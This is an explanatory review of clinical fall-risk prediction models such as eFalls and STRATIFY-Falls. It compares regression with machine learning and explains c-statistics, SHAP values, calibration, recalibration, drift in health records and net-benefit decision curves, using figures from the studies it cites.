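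The rise from 0.72 to 0.82 is harder to explain. Archer and colleagues report how many people in each of four frailty categories did and did not have a fall or fracture. As a rough check, one can calculate from these counts how well the frailty category alone would rank people.

| Ranking by | Wales | Bradford |
|---|---|---|
| Frailty category alone (four levels) | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| eFalls (75 predictors) | 0.72 | 0.82 |

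The crude four-level score and eFalls both improve by 0.10 in Bradford. The improvement therefore has little to do with the quality of eFalls and probably reflects something about Bradford's people or records.

Bradford's larger share of severely frail people explains only a little of the increase. If each frailty category in Bradford had the Welsh risk, the c-statistic for frailty category alone would be about 0.69. The rest of the increase comes from a steeper rise in recorded risk with frailty. In Bradford, severely frail people were about 18 times as likely as fit people to have a recorded fall or fracture, compared with about six times in Wales. This could reflect a real difference between the populations or the same differences in recording that make Bradford's overall rate so low.

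In the table, eFalls improves on a frailty score that practices in England already have by about 0.05 in both places. The gain is modest, but eFalls takes almost no extra work to use once the formula is in the software.

The figures of 0.82 for eFalls and 0.70 for the Alberta model cannot show that regression beats boosted trees, because the two models were tested on different populations. Everyone in the Alberta study had already been in hospital, so the data contained few of the healthy 68-year-olds who are easy to rank below a frail 90-year-old. The Alberta model might score higher among all older residents, and eFalls might score lower among people with an earlier admission.

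### Do complex models beat regression?

The same problem affects any comparison between separate studies. Capodici and colleagues acknowledge this in their review of 19 machine-learning studies, but they still cite the Alberta model as an example of how complex models can predict better with large datasets. Their table includes a LASSO regression built on US insurance claims with an AUC of 0.71, slightly higher than Alberta's. It also includes a perfect AUC of 1.0 from a study of 120 people, which is far more likely to reflect the small sample than the method.

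Several studies in that review report accuracy, the share of all predictions that are correct. This measure is close to useless for an uncommon outcome. At Bradford's base rate of 2.9%, a rule that predicts nobody will fall is 97.1% accurate but identifies none of the people who need help.

Accuracy can be very misleading when injuries are rare, as in the Korean claims study. Heo and colleagues report an accuracy of 65.2% for their CatBoost model at the cut-off they chose. Only 1.0% of people had an injury within three months, so predicting no injuries at all would have been 99.0% accurate but would have missed all 5,555 people who were injured. CatBoost flagged 3,543 of them. Accuracy also depends heavily on the cut-off. Their logistic regression was less accurate (60.3%), mainly because its cut-off flagged 39.7% of people, compared with 34.3% for CatBoost.

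Heo and colleagues found that four tree-based methods ranked people almost no better than logistic regression. They trained all five models on 520,603 people from 2018, using the same 26 predictors, and tested them on 552,731 people from 2019. CatBoost and LightGBM had an AUC of 0.700, XGBoost and random forest (which averages many independent trees) 0.699, and logistic regression 0.698. The gap between CatBoost and logistic regression was statistically significant, but almost any gap would be with half a million people. The comparison may even have slightly favoured the tree-based methods, because the team used one of them, LightGBM, to choose the 26 predictors from 187 candidates.

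In *Predicting first falls among older adults with chronic conditions and polypharmacy*, Larrañaga, Rujas and colleagues (2026) studied 35,197 people in the Basque Country aged 65 and over who had at least two of heart failure, diabetes and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. During 2022 and 2023, 10.6% of them had a fall. The team trained logistic regression, random forest and XGBoost models on three different selections of predictors, and all three methods had an AUC of 0.71.

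The Basque figure is weak evidence of how well the models would forecast falls. A "first fall" here means a fall after 90 days without one, so some of these people had fallen before. More importantly, the study took predictors for people who fell from the 90 days immediately before the fall, but gave everyone else a random index date. A health service cannot choose dates this way because it does not know when anyone will fall. The comparison between the three methods is still fair because they all used the same data.

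The largest comparison concerns hip fractures, which depend on bone strength as well as falls. Axelsson, Litsne and colleagues (2026), in *A clinical decision support tool for accurate hip fracture prediction*, used national registers covering 3,542,647 people in Sweden aged 50 and over. They defined 139,980 variables from diagnoses, prescriptions, procedures and social data, and selected the 2,500 most useful. They trained XGBoost and DeepSurv, a neural-network version of Cox regression, and compared them with ordinary Cox regression, which estimates how much each predictor multiplies the rate of an event. They tested the models on held-out data from 354,261 people.

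For fractures within one year, DeepSurv and XGBoost had an AUC of 0.89 and Cox regression had 0.87. Some of that gap may come from the number of predictors, because the Cox models used at most 400. Cutting DeepSurv from 2,500 predictors to 35 lowered its AUC only to 0.88. Healthcare in Europe's *Advancing hip fracture prediction with AI* (2026) quotes the researchers as suggesting that the advance may be "less about a particular algorithm" than about better use of routine data.

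| Population | Outcome | Regression | Machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korea | Emergency visit or admission with a fall-type injury within 3 months | 0.698 | 0.699 to 0.700 |
| Basque Country | Fall after 90 days without one | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Sweden | Hip fracture within 1 year | 0.87 | 0.89 |

Most of the full DeepSurv model's ability to rank people over ten years probably comes from age. Hip fractures are rare in people in their fifties and common in people in their eighties, and the Swedish study included both. The people who broke a hip during the study were on average 77.5 years old at the start, and the others 65.4. If both sets of ages roughly follow a bell curve, age alone would give a c-statistic of about 0.8, close to the full model's ten-year AUC of 0.82. The high Swedish figures therefore do not mean that registers are better than other records at predicting falls.

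The model looks better when compared with current practice. Many Swedish clinics look for people at risk of another fracture by following up those who have just had one. Axelsson and colleagues found that a fracture in the past year identified only 12% of the people who would break a hip within two years, with an AUC of 0.55. At the cut-off used, DeepSurv identified 84% of them, but it also flagged 21% of the people who did not break a hip, compared with 2% when using recent fracture alone. Nobody has yet tested the model outside Sweden.

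The study by Ye and colleagues in Maine is at least a partial exception to the pattern. They tried XGBoost, random forest, LASSO and two other methods, and report that XGBoost ranked people best. But they chose the winner by its performance on the test data, which makes its c-statistic of 0.807 slightly too high. Their records also included laboratory results and doctors' diagnoses of abnormal gait, so the high c-statistic may be due more to the data than to the method.

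Sharma (2023), who also led the Alberta falls study, used the province's administrative data in *Predicting Adverse Outcomes in At-Risk Populations with Machine Learning Methods* to predict emergency visits, hospital stays and deaths in the 30 days after a patient received an opioid. XGBoost and logistic regression tied here too, both with an AUC of 0.88, so a regression would probably come close to CatBoost for falls as well. The AUC was also much higher than for falls, which suggests that fall prediction is limited by what the records contain, although the two groups of patients differ too much for a direct comparison.

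The methods' similar performance is unsurprising because many predictors in these datasets are yes-or-no facts, such as whether a person has Parkinson's disease. A tree can capture no more from a single yes-or-no fact than a regression coefficient can. Trees have an advantage only when the effect of one predictor depends strongly on another, or when risk changes with age or another quantity in a way that a simple curve cannot fit.

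In nearly all of these comparisons, researchers reduced each person's history to counts and flags before training the models. A model trained on the full sequence of dated records, or on the text of clinical notes, might find patterns that those summaries remove.

### SHAP values, and using them to improve a regression

A clinician can see from a regression which predictors raised a patient's risk. A model made of several hundred decision trees is much harder to interpret, so researchers often use SHAP values (SHapley Additive exPlanations), which divide one person's prediction among the predictors. The method comes from the mathematician Lloyd Shapley's rule for sharing the proceeds of a joint effort among the participants.

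A model with two predictors, age and sedative use, might have an average prediction of 5%. For one woman, the prediction would be 9% knowing only her age, 8% knowing only that she takes a sedative, and 16% knowing both. Age therefore adds 4 percentage points if it is counted first and 8 if it is counted second, while the sedative adds 3 if counted first and 7 if counted second. The SHAP value is the average over both orders, so age gets 6 points and the sedative gets 5. Together they make up the 11 points between the average prediction and hers. With more predictors, the calculation averages over every possible order or, for tree models, uses a shortcut that gives the same result. Software usually works in log-odds instead of percentages.

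Heo and colleagues used SHAP values to explain the predicted risk for a patient in Korea who later had an injury. An earlier fall-related injury, Parkinson's disease and the use of 18 medicines raised the predicted risk, while being male, aged 70 to 74 and without a recent hospital visit lowered it. Researchers also average the size of the SHAP values over everyone to find which predictors matter most in the model as a whole. In the Korean study these were age and sex, followed by the number of medicines. In the Basque study they were recent emergency visits, age and having a caregiver.

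A predictor can have a large SHAP value without causing falls. Of the people who fell, 56% had a caregiver, compared with 34% of those who did not fall, presumably because people who need a caregiver are frail.

SHAP values also differ between models that rank people equally well. In the Basque study, mild liver disease was among the ten most influential predictors for logistic regression, but not for random forest or XGBoost, even though all three had the same AUC. A doctor could therefore get a different impression of the same patient depending on which model's explanation they saw.

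Yan and Tsaftaris (2026) used SHAP values to improve a regression rather than to explain individual predictions. Their study is the published version of the Lothian work, now with a fixed one-year outcome. Of 220,341 people aged 50 and over, 8,489 (3.85%) had a fall or related injury within a year. The researchers first trained a random survival forest, a version of random forest that predicts the time until an event. They then used its SHAP values to decide which predictors to drop from a Cox regression, which to model with a curve and which pairs to give an interaction term.

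The researchers dropped 15 of the 59 candidate predictors and added nonlinear terms for age, frailty, body mass index and area deprivation. They also let the effect of age vary with frailty, stroke, osteoporosis and loop diuretic use. The C-index, the time-to-event equivalent of the c-statistic, rose from 0.715 to 0.719. Both figures come from Cox regressions, so the 0.004 gain is not evidence that machine learning outperforms regression.

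These results help to explain why the forest and the regression so often rank people about equally well. The forest could fit any curve or combination in the data, yet adding the ones that stood out barely changed the ranking. The risk factors in these records seem mostly to add up on the log scale, as a regression assumes. This evidence is not conclusive, because SHAP values may not reveal more complicated patterns and the researchers tested the model only on people from the same region.

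A regression improved in this way can even rank patients better than the forest. In an earlier version of the work, Yan and colleagues tried the method on a public dataset of breast-cancer patients. The improved regression had a C-index of 0.687, compared with 0.673 for the forest and 0.665 for the original Cox regression.

The method helped more when the researchers started with all 409 available features. A plain Cox regression using all of them had a C-index of 0.713, slightly below the 0.715 it reached with 59, probably because it had begun to fit chance patterns. After the SHAP analysis removed 304 features, the C-index rose to 0.722, which was 0.003 higher than the best regression that started from 59 features.

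## Whether a predicted risk of 10% means 10%

Regression and boosted trees rank people about equally well, and a ranking is enough for a service that works down a list until its appointments run out. The probabilities must also be right if a service invites everyone above a 10% risk, or if a doctor tells a patient their chance of a fall. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019) point out in *Calibration* that researchers assess the accuracy of these probabilities far less often than the ranking.

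QRISK2 and a version of the Framingham score, for example, both estimate the ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease. In a test on two million British patients, Framingham ranked people very slightly better, with an AUC of 0.776 compared with 0.771. But it overestimated their risk, which AUC does not measure, while QRISK2 was well calibrated. At the usual 20% threshold, QRISK2 would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, and Framingham would select 206.

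The Korean CatBoost model ranks people only moderately well, but when Heo and colleagues divided people into ten groups by predicted risk, predicted and observed injury rates in the following year's claims agreed across the groups. Data from a new place would be a harder test.

### The calibration plot and three numbers

To draw a calibration plot, researchers sort people by predicted risk and divide them into groups of equal size. For each group, they plot the average predicted risk on the horizontal axis and the share who had the outcome on the vertical axis. If the model is well calibrated, the points lie on the diagonal. A point below the diagonal means the model overestimated that group's risk. Researchers usually add a smooth curve. Van Calster and colleagues cite a suggested minimum of 200 people with the outcome and 200 without it for this curve.

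The simplest summary number is the observed-to-expected ratio:

O/E = number of people who had the outcome ÷ sum of everyone's predicted risks

Calibration-in-the-large (CITL) measures the same average error on the log-odds scale. Researchers fit this equation to the new data, where logit(p) is the log-odds, ln(p ÷ (1 − p)), and LP is the model's linear predictor:

logit(p) = CITL + LP

They leave each person's linear predictor unchanged and estimate a single number to add to everyone's. Ideally this number is 0, and a negative value means the model overestimated risk.

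For the calibration slope, they also estimate a multiplier:

logit(p) = a + b × LP

The slope, b, is ideally 1. A slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme, which is typical of a model that has fitted chance patterns in its training data, while a slope above 1 means they are too close together. *Estimation of required sample size for external validation of risk models* gives both equations and notes that the first equation is the second with b fixed at 1.

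The number a in the second equation is the error for a person whose LP is 0, which means a predicted risk of 50%. Hardly anyone in a general population has such a high risk of a recorded fall, so a can be far from the average error (the CITL), although the two are easily confused.

Each measure can take its ideal value even when the predictions are bad. A model can have an O/E of 1 if it overestimates high risks and underestimates low ones by the same number of events, and a slope of 1 if it doubles everyone's odds. Stevens and Poppe, in an abstract in *Methods for Evaluation of medical prediction Models, Tests And Biomarkers (MEMTAB) 2018*, found that 30 of 40 recent papers that used the slope interpreted it as a measure of calibration. They argue that it does not necessarily measure calibration. Even a CITL of 0 and a slope of 1 together do not guarantee that the curve follows the diagonal,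 so Van Calster and colleagues recommend reporting the plot as well.

### eFalls moves from Wales to Bradford

In the Welsh data, eFalls predictions of up to 20% were close to the observed risks, but the model overestimated risk for the 5% of people with the highest predictions. A good fit is unsurprising because the developers had fitted the model to the same people. When they tested it on deprivation groups left out of the fitting, the average observed-to-expected ratio (O/E) was 0.88 (confidence interval 0.53 to 1.46). Most of the overestimation was among people with no deprivation score.

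In Bradford, predicted risks were too high across the whole range.

| Measure | Ideal | Original eFalls in Bradford | After recalibration in Bradford |
|---|---|---|---|
| O/E ratio | 1 | 0.43 | 1.00 |
| Calibration-in-the-large | 0 | −0.93 | 0.00 |
| Calibration slope | 1 | 1.25 | 1.00 |
| C-statistic | 1 | 0.82 | 0.82 |

An observed-to-expected (O/E) ratio of 0.43 means the model predicted that about 5,500 people would have a fall or fracture, and 2,389 did. Archer and colleagues describe the risk as "slightly overestimated on average", which understates an error of more than a factor of two.

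Adding the CITL of −0.931 to the log-odds of a person's predicted risk gives a corrected risk. A predicted risk of 20% has odds of 0.25 and log-odds of −1.386. Adding the CITL gives −2.317, which converts back to a risk of 9.0%. A service that invites everyone with a predicted risk above 10% would therefore invite this person, although their corrected risk is below the threshold. The same correction reduces a predicted risk of 10% to 4.2%.

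Archer and colleagues attribute the overestimation to the higher rate of falls in Wales, but this can only be part of the explanation. The Bradford rate is 60% of the Welsh rate (2.9% compared with 4.9%), so a model that predicted the Welsh average in Bradford would have had an O/E of 0.60. eFalls did worse because it predicted an average risk of about 6.8%, well above the Welsh average. It predicted more falls in Bradford because the records there describe a frailer population, but the recorded fall rate was lower. If people in each frailty category had fallen at the Welsh rate, Bradford's rate would have been 6.5%, close to the predicted 6.8%. The gap probably comes from differences in how the two places record illness and falls, so some of the "overestimated" risk in Bradford may be real risk that is missing from the hospital data.

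The slope of 1.25 means that the predicted risks in Bradford were also too close together. This is consistent with the steeper rise in recorded falls with frailty there, which also explains much of Bradford's higher c-statistic. Overfitting is not the problem, because it would have pushed the slope below 1.

### What recalibration can repair

Archer and colleagues recalibrated eFalls by fitting the equation for the slope to the Bradford data and then using the fitted a and b to correct every prediction:

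logit(p) = a + b × LP

This keeps all 75 predictors and their relative weights. It requires only two new numbers, so a health authority can do it with far less data than it would need to build a model. The table compares adding only the CITL with making a full correction, which uses a slope of 1.25 and an illustrative a of −0.45. That value of a roughly fits the other Bradford figures.

| Original prediction | CITL added | Both a and b corrected |
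|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.0% | 1.6% |
| 10% | 4.2% | 3.9% |
| 20% | 9.0% | 10.1% |
| 40% | 20.8% | 27.7% |

The two corrections agree fairly well in the middle of the range, where a service is likely to set its threshold. They differ more for people at very high risk, because the slope spreads the predictions out again.

Recalibration does not change how patients are ranked by risk, so the c-statistic stays the same. It also cannot correct a predictor's wrong weight in the new population, or a calibration curve that bends away from the diagonal in the middle. Those problems require new coefficients. Van Calster and colleagues describe a range of updates, from changing only the intercept to re-estimating the whole model, which needs a relatively large sample.

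After recalibration, the overall O/E was 1.00, the CITL 0.00 and the slope 1.00. These perfect scores don't show that the model would be well calibrated in new patients, because logistic regression chooses a and b so that the total predicted risk equals the number of events in the data, and would have produced the same scores from almost any starting model. Archer and colleagues acknowledge that they tested the recalibrated model only on the data used to recalibrate it, and they do not recommend it for practice without further validation. They recommend the original eFalls instead, while suggesting that regions examine local recalibration.

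The caution is reasonable, but it leaves a service in Bradford with a formula known to predict more than twice as many events as occur. The recalibration estimates only two numbers from 2,389 events, so it is unlikely to overfit much. The larger risk is that next year's records will differ from those of 2019, or that the correction will not suit a particular practice. The developers could test for changes over time by applying the recalibrated formula to a later year, and for differences between practices by recalibrating on some practices and testing on the others.

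### One correction for 76 practices

The Bradford data came from 76 general practices, and the size of the error varied widely among them. Archer and colleagues combined the practices in a random-effects meta-analysis, which estimates how much performance varies between practices. The 95% prediction interval for the O/E ran from 0.19 to 0.96, so in a new practice from the same area, eFalls might predict anywhere from about five times as many events as occur to almost exactly the right number.

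Recalibration moved the whole interval upwards, to between 0.48 and 2.16, but did not make it much narrower, because a regional correction changes everyone's prediction by the same formula, wherever they are registered. It roughly divides each practice's O/E by the regional figure of 0.43. A practice that started at 0.19 moves to about 0.45, and one that started at 0.96 moves to about 2.2. The second practice's predictions were nearly perfect before the correction and are less than half as high as they should be after it.

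The true spread between practices may be smaller than the almost fivefold difference implied by the O/E interval. The prediction interval for the CITL ran from −1.38 to −0.37, which corresponds to multiplying the odds by between 0.25 and 0.69, a less than threefold difference. For an uncommon outcome, the two measures should show nearly the same spread. The O/E interval may include some chance variation, since the average practice had only 31 people with a fall or fracture. Even a threefold difference would matter to a service that uses one risk threshold for the whole region.

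Calibration also varied widely in Wales, where the prediction interval for O/E across the 455 practices whose records the developers used to build eFalls ran from 0.14 to 2.24. Practices differ in how thoroughly they code illnesses, and their patients use different hospitals, which may record falls differently. A model with good average calibration across a country can therefore be poorly calibrated in most of the practices that use it.

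An average can look excellent for the same reason. *External validation of clinical prediction models using big datasets from e-health records* describes a model for diagnosing deep vein thrombosis that researchers tested in 12 studies. The ratio of expected to observed cases (the inverse of O/E) averaged 1.02, but its confidence interval ran from 0.79 to 1.32. With 1,897 cases, chance alone would give an interval of only about 5% either side, so the ratio must have differed between studies.

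Each practice could in principle have its own correction, but the average Bradford practice, with 31 events a year, would need more than six years to collect the 200 events that Van Calster and colleagues mention for a calibration curve. It is more realistic to estimate all the corrections together and pull those of small practices towards the regional average. Developers can at least show how calibration varies between practices. *Clustered flexible calibration plots for binary outcomes using random effects modeling* proposes plots that show the average curve and a prediction interval for the range a new centre might face.

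### The opposite error in working-age adults

eFalls overestimated risk in Bradford and underestimated it in a much younger group. Chen, Marino and colleagues (2026), in *Extending eFall risk prediction to working-age adults*, applied the unchanged formula to 32,410 people aged 18 to 65 under the care of an NHS trust in Wakefield that provides mental health and learning disability services. Their average age was 37. Within a year, 670 of them (2.07%) had an emergency visit or admission for a fall or fracture. The c-statistic was 0.78 and the O/E was 1.60, so about 60% more people had the outcome than the model predicted.

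Chen and colleagues call this counterintuitive because the rate in Wakefield was lower than in Wales, and a model from a high-rate population usually overestimates risk in a low-rate one. But the formula bases its predictions on each person's characteristics, and it predicted an average risk of only about 1.3% in this group because most of the people were young and at least half took no medicines. The developers had fitted the effect of age to people over 65, so applying it to a 35-year-old means extrapolating. Someone comparing only base rates would have predicted the wrong direction of error in Wakefield and too small an error in Bradford. Van Calster and colleagues describe a similarly surprising case, in which a model for coronary artery disease overestimated risk in Innsbruck although the disease was more common there (44%) than in the data used to build the model (31%).

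Chen and colleagues also report a CITL of 1.36, which does not fit an O/E of 1.60. An O/E of 1.60 corresponds to a CITL of about 0.5, since the natural logarithm of 1.60 is 0.47. With the slope fixed at 1, a CITL of 1.36 would multiply everyone's predicted odds by 3.9, and well over 4% of the group would have had a fall or fracture.

The methods suggest an explanation. Chen and colleagues define CITL as a measure of average under- or overprediction, but they do not state that they fixed the slope at 1. The only calibration equation they write out is the one for recalibration, which estimates a and b together. The 1.36 looks like the a from that equation, so it would describe the error at a predicted risk of 50%. A more typical person in this group has an LP of around −4, a risk of 1.8%. For that person, the reported slope of 1.222 gives a total correction of:

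1.357 + (1.222 − 1) × (−4) = 0.47

This is almost exactly the logarithm of the reported O/E.

The confidence interval supports the same explanation. By the variance formula in *Estimation of required sample size for external validation of risk models*, a true CITL based on 670 events should have a 95% interval of about ±0.08. The reported interval, 1.03 to 1.70, is four times as wide. An intercept estimated together with the slope would have an interval about that wide, because any error in the slope grows as the line extends from an LP of −4 to 0. The mismatch between O/E and CITL also appears among people with neither a mental health condition nor a learning disability, whose O/E was 1.37 and reported CITL was 2.37.

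*Interpretable and Calibrated Classification of Clinical Data Using Supervised Feature Binarization* also estimates the intercept and slope together and treats the intercept as calibration-in-the-large (CITL). The confusion matters because Chen and colleagues compare their 1.36 directly with Bradford's −0.93, which does fit its O/E and so appears to be a true CITL. A reader would conclude that the error was larger in Wakefield than in Bradford, when it was smaller. A service that added 1.36 to everyone's log-odds would turn a predicted risk of 5% into 17%, whereas the full recalibration equation gives 9.6%.

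Chen and colleagues recalibrated the model as the eFalls team had, and likewise tested it on the same people. They describe a single correction for the whole group, yet report an O/E of exactly 1.000 in every subgroup afterwards. A single correction could not have done this, because it would have left most of the gap between the original O/E of 1.21 for men and 2.06 for women. The subgroup figures probably come from recalibrating each subgroup separately.

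They also suggest re-estimating the effect of age while leaving the other coefficients unchanged. This addresses the most obvious weakness of using eFalls in younger people and, unlike simple recalibration, could also improve how it ranks people by risk.

If the reported figures are joint estimates, as they appear to be, a predicted risk of 10% from the same formula corresponds to an actual risk of about 4% in Bradford and about 21% in the Wakefield group. The Wakefield figure is uncertain because very few people in that group had predictions that high.

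### A model that was wrong in both directions

STRATIFY-Falls, the British model for people who might need blood-pressure treatment, had even larger errors. Its developers tested it on 3.8 million people from general practices that used different record software from those in the development data.

| Period | C-statistic | O/E, original model | O/E, recalibrated model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.87 | 0.16 | Not recalibrated |
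| 5 years | 0.84 | 1.70 | 1.91 |
| 10 years | 0.83 | 1.68 | 1.84 |

The model predicted about six times too many serious falls in the first year and far too few over five and ten years. It ranked people by risk very well over all three periods. The developers had recalibrated the five- and ten-year versions on the development data, where the original versions overestimated high risks. In the new data, the same correction brought the calibration curve closer to the diagonal for predicted risks up to 20% but made the average error slightly larger. Recalibration helps only when the data used for it resemble the population in which the model will be used.

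The miscalibration surprised the developers because the two populations had similar characteristics. *Development and external validation of a risk prediction model for falls* suggests that the databases may have recorded or coded falls differently. That could explain the errors at five and ten years, since the second database had more recorded falls, but it does not explain the first-year error well. Among people who fell, the median time to the fall was 4.3 years in both databases, and the quartiles were almost the same. If the timing of falls was similar, a model that predicted too few over five years should also have predicted too few in the first. A mistake in the one-year equation or in how the researchers applied it would explain this more simply, and someone should rule that out before a service uses the one-year equation.

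*Predicting falls-related admissions in older adults in Alberta, Canada* reports an observed rate of 40% to 50% among the people its model ranked highest. The model would be well calibrated for those people if it had predicted risks of around 45%, and badly calibrated if it had predicted 20% or 80%.

### Why good calibration does not last

A model that is well calibrated in one year can later become inaccurate even if its formula stays the same. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* lists changes in patients, treatments, measurement and record-keeping among the causes. It argues that every model has an expiry date, which is usually unstated.

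A recent change in English hospital records could affect a fall-risk index in this way. Some hospital trusts used to record same-day emergency care (hospital treatment without an overnight stay) as an admission, but NHS England now requires them to record it in the emergency care data. Birmingham City Observatory's *Emergency admissions for falls ICP outcomes framework resident locality* warns that this may reduce the number of recorded falls admissions among people over 65, and that nobody can accurately identify the affected visits in existing data.

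STRATIFY-Falls counts hospital admissions and deaths but not emergency visits, so it would appear to overestimate risk as soon as a local hospital switched to the new recording rule, even if just as many people fell. eFalls also counts emergency visits, so it should be less affected if the emergency records include a diagnosis on its code list. Early adopters switched in 2021/22, and NHS England's *Impact of changes to recording of Same Day Emergency Care activity* describes a long transition in which providers switched at different times. According to Telstra Health, a health-data company, the deadline moved from July 2024 to July 2025. The problem is harder to correct because a single regional correction during those years would have combined hospitals using the old rule with hospitals using the new one.

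The pandemic changed the number of hospital visits more abruptly. Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Department of Health and Social Care* reproduces government figures for fall-related hospital episodes among people aged 65 and over in England. The number rose every year from 283,794 in 2012/13 to 360,677 in 2019/20, then dropped by 7% to 334,418 in 2020/21. In Australia, the national health statistics agency, AIHW, found that admissions for falls dipped in March 2020 and January 2022, and thinks the dips were probably related to COVID-19 disruption. People may have fallen less because they went out less, or they may have avoided hospital after a fall. In either case, a model trained on 2020 data would learn the lower rate and might underestimate risk once hospital use recovered.

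The earlier rise in England is harder to interpret because the figures count periods of care under one consultant, of which one patient can have several, and because the older population also grew. The rise therefore does not show that risk increased for a person of a given age and health. Both eFalls datasets end before the pandemic, in March 2019 for Wales and December 2019 for Bradford, so their calibration figures come from a health system that has since changed.

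### When prevention works

Successful prevention also makes a model look worse. Suppose that an index correctly gives 1,000 people a risk of 20% each, so 200 of them would fall without help. The service invites them all to an exercise programme, 600 take part, and the programme prevents a quarter of the 120 falls expected among them. The number of people who fall drops from 200 to 170, and the O/E drops from 1 to 0.85. An analyst who did not know about the programme would conclude that the model overestimates risk.

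*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives an example of this from a warning system for dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis. When doctors respond to a warning with fluids and drugs that prevent the drop, the warning later counts as a false alarm.

Routine recalibration can then undo the benefit. If the analyst corrects the predictions to match the 170 falls, a person whose risk without help is still 11% may have a predicted risk below the 10% threshold and no longer be invited. Falls among such people would rise again, and the next recalibration would raise the predictions. The service would alternate between two formulas even though the underlying risk had not changed.

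*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* shows mathematically that a model which is well calibrated both before and after its introduction has not changed outcomes and is therefore useless for decisions. This is a good reason not to treat stable calibration as success. In a real service, however, O/E could be 1 even though the model had helped to prevent falls, for example if more complete coding added as many recorded falls as prevention removed.

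To separate the two effects, a health system has to record whom it contacted and what help they received. It could then check calibration among people who had not yet been offered help. Comparing participants with people who declined would be less reliable, because those who decline may be frailer or less able to travel. If the service cannot see everyone at once, it could choose at random whom to invite first and check the predicted risks against the falls recorded among those still waiting.

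## Choosing whom to contact, and what the choice is worth

A falls service that cannot see everyone can use predicted risks to choose whom to contact in two ways. It can invite everyone above a risk threshold, such as 10%, or start with the person at highest risk and work down until its places run out. The first method depends on calibration and the second mainly on ranking, so a model can be good enough for one but not the other.

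### A threshold or a ranked list

If a service contacts everyone above a risk threshold, people with the same predicted risk get the same offer, however many others qualify. But the service does not control how many people it invites, and any error in the predicted probabilities changes that number.

A ranked list fixes the workload, since a clinic with 500 places invites the top 500 people. But whether someone is invited then depends on who else is on the list. A woman with a 12% risk might be invited in one district but not in the next, where more people are frail or the clinic is smaller.

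*Training and Interpreting Machine Learning Algorithms to Evaluate Fall Risk* (Patterson, Engstrom and colleagues, 2019) describes a model from a university hospital in Wisconsin that suits only the second method. It used emergency department records to predict which patients aged 65 and over would come back with a fall within six months, so that the hospital could refer the likeliest ones to its falls clinic. *Adapting and Interpreting Machine Learning Techniques in the Biomedical and Clinical Domains* (Engstrom, 2019) gives a longer account of the same work. Only 8.8% of visits led to such a return, so the team duplicated those records in the training data until they made up half of it. This can help an algorithm learn about a rare outcome, but it makes the predicted risks far too high. That wouldn't affect a clinic that fills ten places a week with the highest-ranked patients, but a clinic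 that invites everyone above a 10% risk could end up inviting nearly everyone.

Emergency departments also cannot rank a week's patients before sending the first one home, so the team looked for the cut-off score that would have produced a given number of referrals a week in past data. This cut-off applies a ranked list one patient at a time, although it resembles a risk threshold. It works even with badly calibrated scores, as long as the mix of patients stays the same.

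Calibration still matters for a ranked list in two situations. If the model overestimates risk in some practices more than in others, a regional list will put patients from those practices ahead of people elsewhere who are more likely to fall. A manager deciding whether to pay for another 100 places also needs to know the actual risk of the next 100 people, which the ranking does not provide.

The c-statistic is also an imperfect way to judge a ranked list, because it measures performance across the whole population, while a small clinic sees only the patients at the top. Engstrom tested this on a different outcome, a return to the emergency department for any reason within 60 days. One model, trained to identify the five highest-risk patients each week, had a c-statistic of 0.52, barely better than chance. A standard version of the same method had a c-statistic of 0.59. Yet with five places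 a week, the specialised model needed an estimated 11.3 referrals to prevent one return, compared with 13.2 for the standard one. The confidence intervals overlap heavily (9.5 to 23.7 and 9.3 to 38.0), so the specialised model may not be better, but the example shows that the c-statistic can be a poor guide to performance at the top of the list.

### Net benefit

Choosing a threshold means deciding how many unnecessary assessments are acceptable for each useful one. Suppose that assessing a person who would otherwise fall is worth B, and that assessing a person who would not fall costs C, counting staff time and the patient's trouble. For someone whose risk is p, the assessment is worthwhile on average if:

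p × B > (1 − p) × C

The threshold, t, is the risk at which the two sides are equal. Rearranging gives:

C ÷ B = t ÷ (1 − t)

At a threshold of 10%, the service accepts nine unnecessary assessments for each useful one, compared with three at a threshold of 25%.

Net benefit applies this exchange rate to a whole list. TP (true positives) is the number of people on the list who go on to fall, FP (false positives) is the number who do not, and n is everyone the model assessed:

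net benefit = TP ÷ n − (FP ÷ n) × t ÷ (1 − t)

Suppose that a model assesses 1,000 people and flags 100, of whom 15 fall. At a threshold of 10%, the net benefit is:

0.015 − 0.085 × (1 ÷ 9) = 0.006

The list is worth as much as finding about six people who will fall, per 1,000 assessed, without a single unnecessary assessment. If the service values the same list at a threshold of 25%, the result is:

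0.015 − 0.085 × (1 ÷ 3) = −0.013

The patients are the same, but each unnecessary assessment now counts three times as heavily, so the service would do better to contact nobody. A list has a positive net benefit whenever the share of people on it who fall is higher than the threshold. Here 15% fall, so the net benefit is positive at any threshold below 15%.

A decision curve plots a model's net benefit across a range of thresholds, with the model flagging fewer people as the threshold rises. The plot normally also shows the net benefit of contacting nobody, which is always 0, and of contacting everyone. Contacting everyone works well at very low thresholds and badly at high ones. If 5% of people fall, for example, its net benefit is −0.056 at a threshold of 10%. A model is useful at a given threshold only if its net benefit is higher than both alternatives. The highest possible net benefit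 is the base rate, which a model would reach by flagging everyone who falls and nobody else.

An assessment is "useful" here if the person would have fallen without it, whether or not it prevents the fall. If a programme prevents a quarter of falls, a service with a 10% threshold accepts 40 assessments for each fall prevented among people at the threshold. A less effective programme needs a higher threshold, because each correct referral is worth less. If a service chose 10% and then learned that its programme was half as effective as assumed, the acceptable ratio would change from one useful assessment for every nine others to two for every nine, and the threshold would rise to 18%.

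### eFalls and Alberta on the decision curve

A group of clinicians, with patients and members of the public, chose thresholds of 10% to 25% for eFalls before anyone calculated the results, so the developers could not pick the range in which their model looked best.

| Population | Version of eFalls | Result at thresholds of 10% to 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Wales | Original | Net benefit from 0.008 down to 0 |
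| Bradford | Original | No better than contacting nobody |
| Bradford | Recalibrated | Better than contacting everyone or nobody, up to 18% |

Archer and colleagues describe the 0.008 as eight extra correctly identified falls or fractures per 1,000 people, "over and above" those falsely identified. Unnecessary referrals can still far outnumber correct ones, though this wording could suggest otherwise. At a 10% threshold, a list of 20 people who fall and 108 who do not, drawn from 1,000 people, would also score 0.008, because 108 unnecessary assessments cancel out 12 useful ones. A perfect model would have scored 0.049 in Wales, so eFalls reached about a sixth of the maximum, on the data used to build it.

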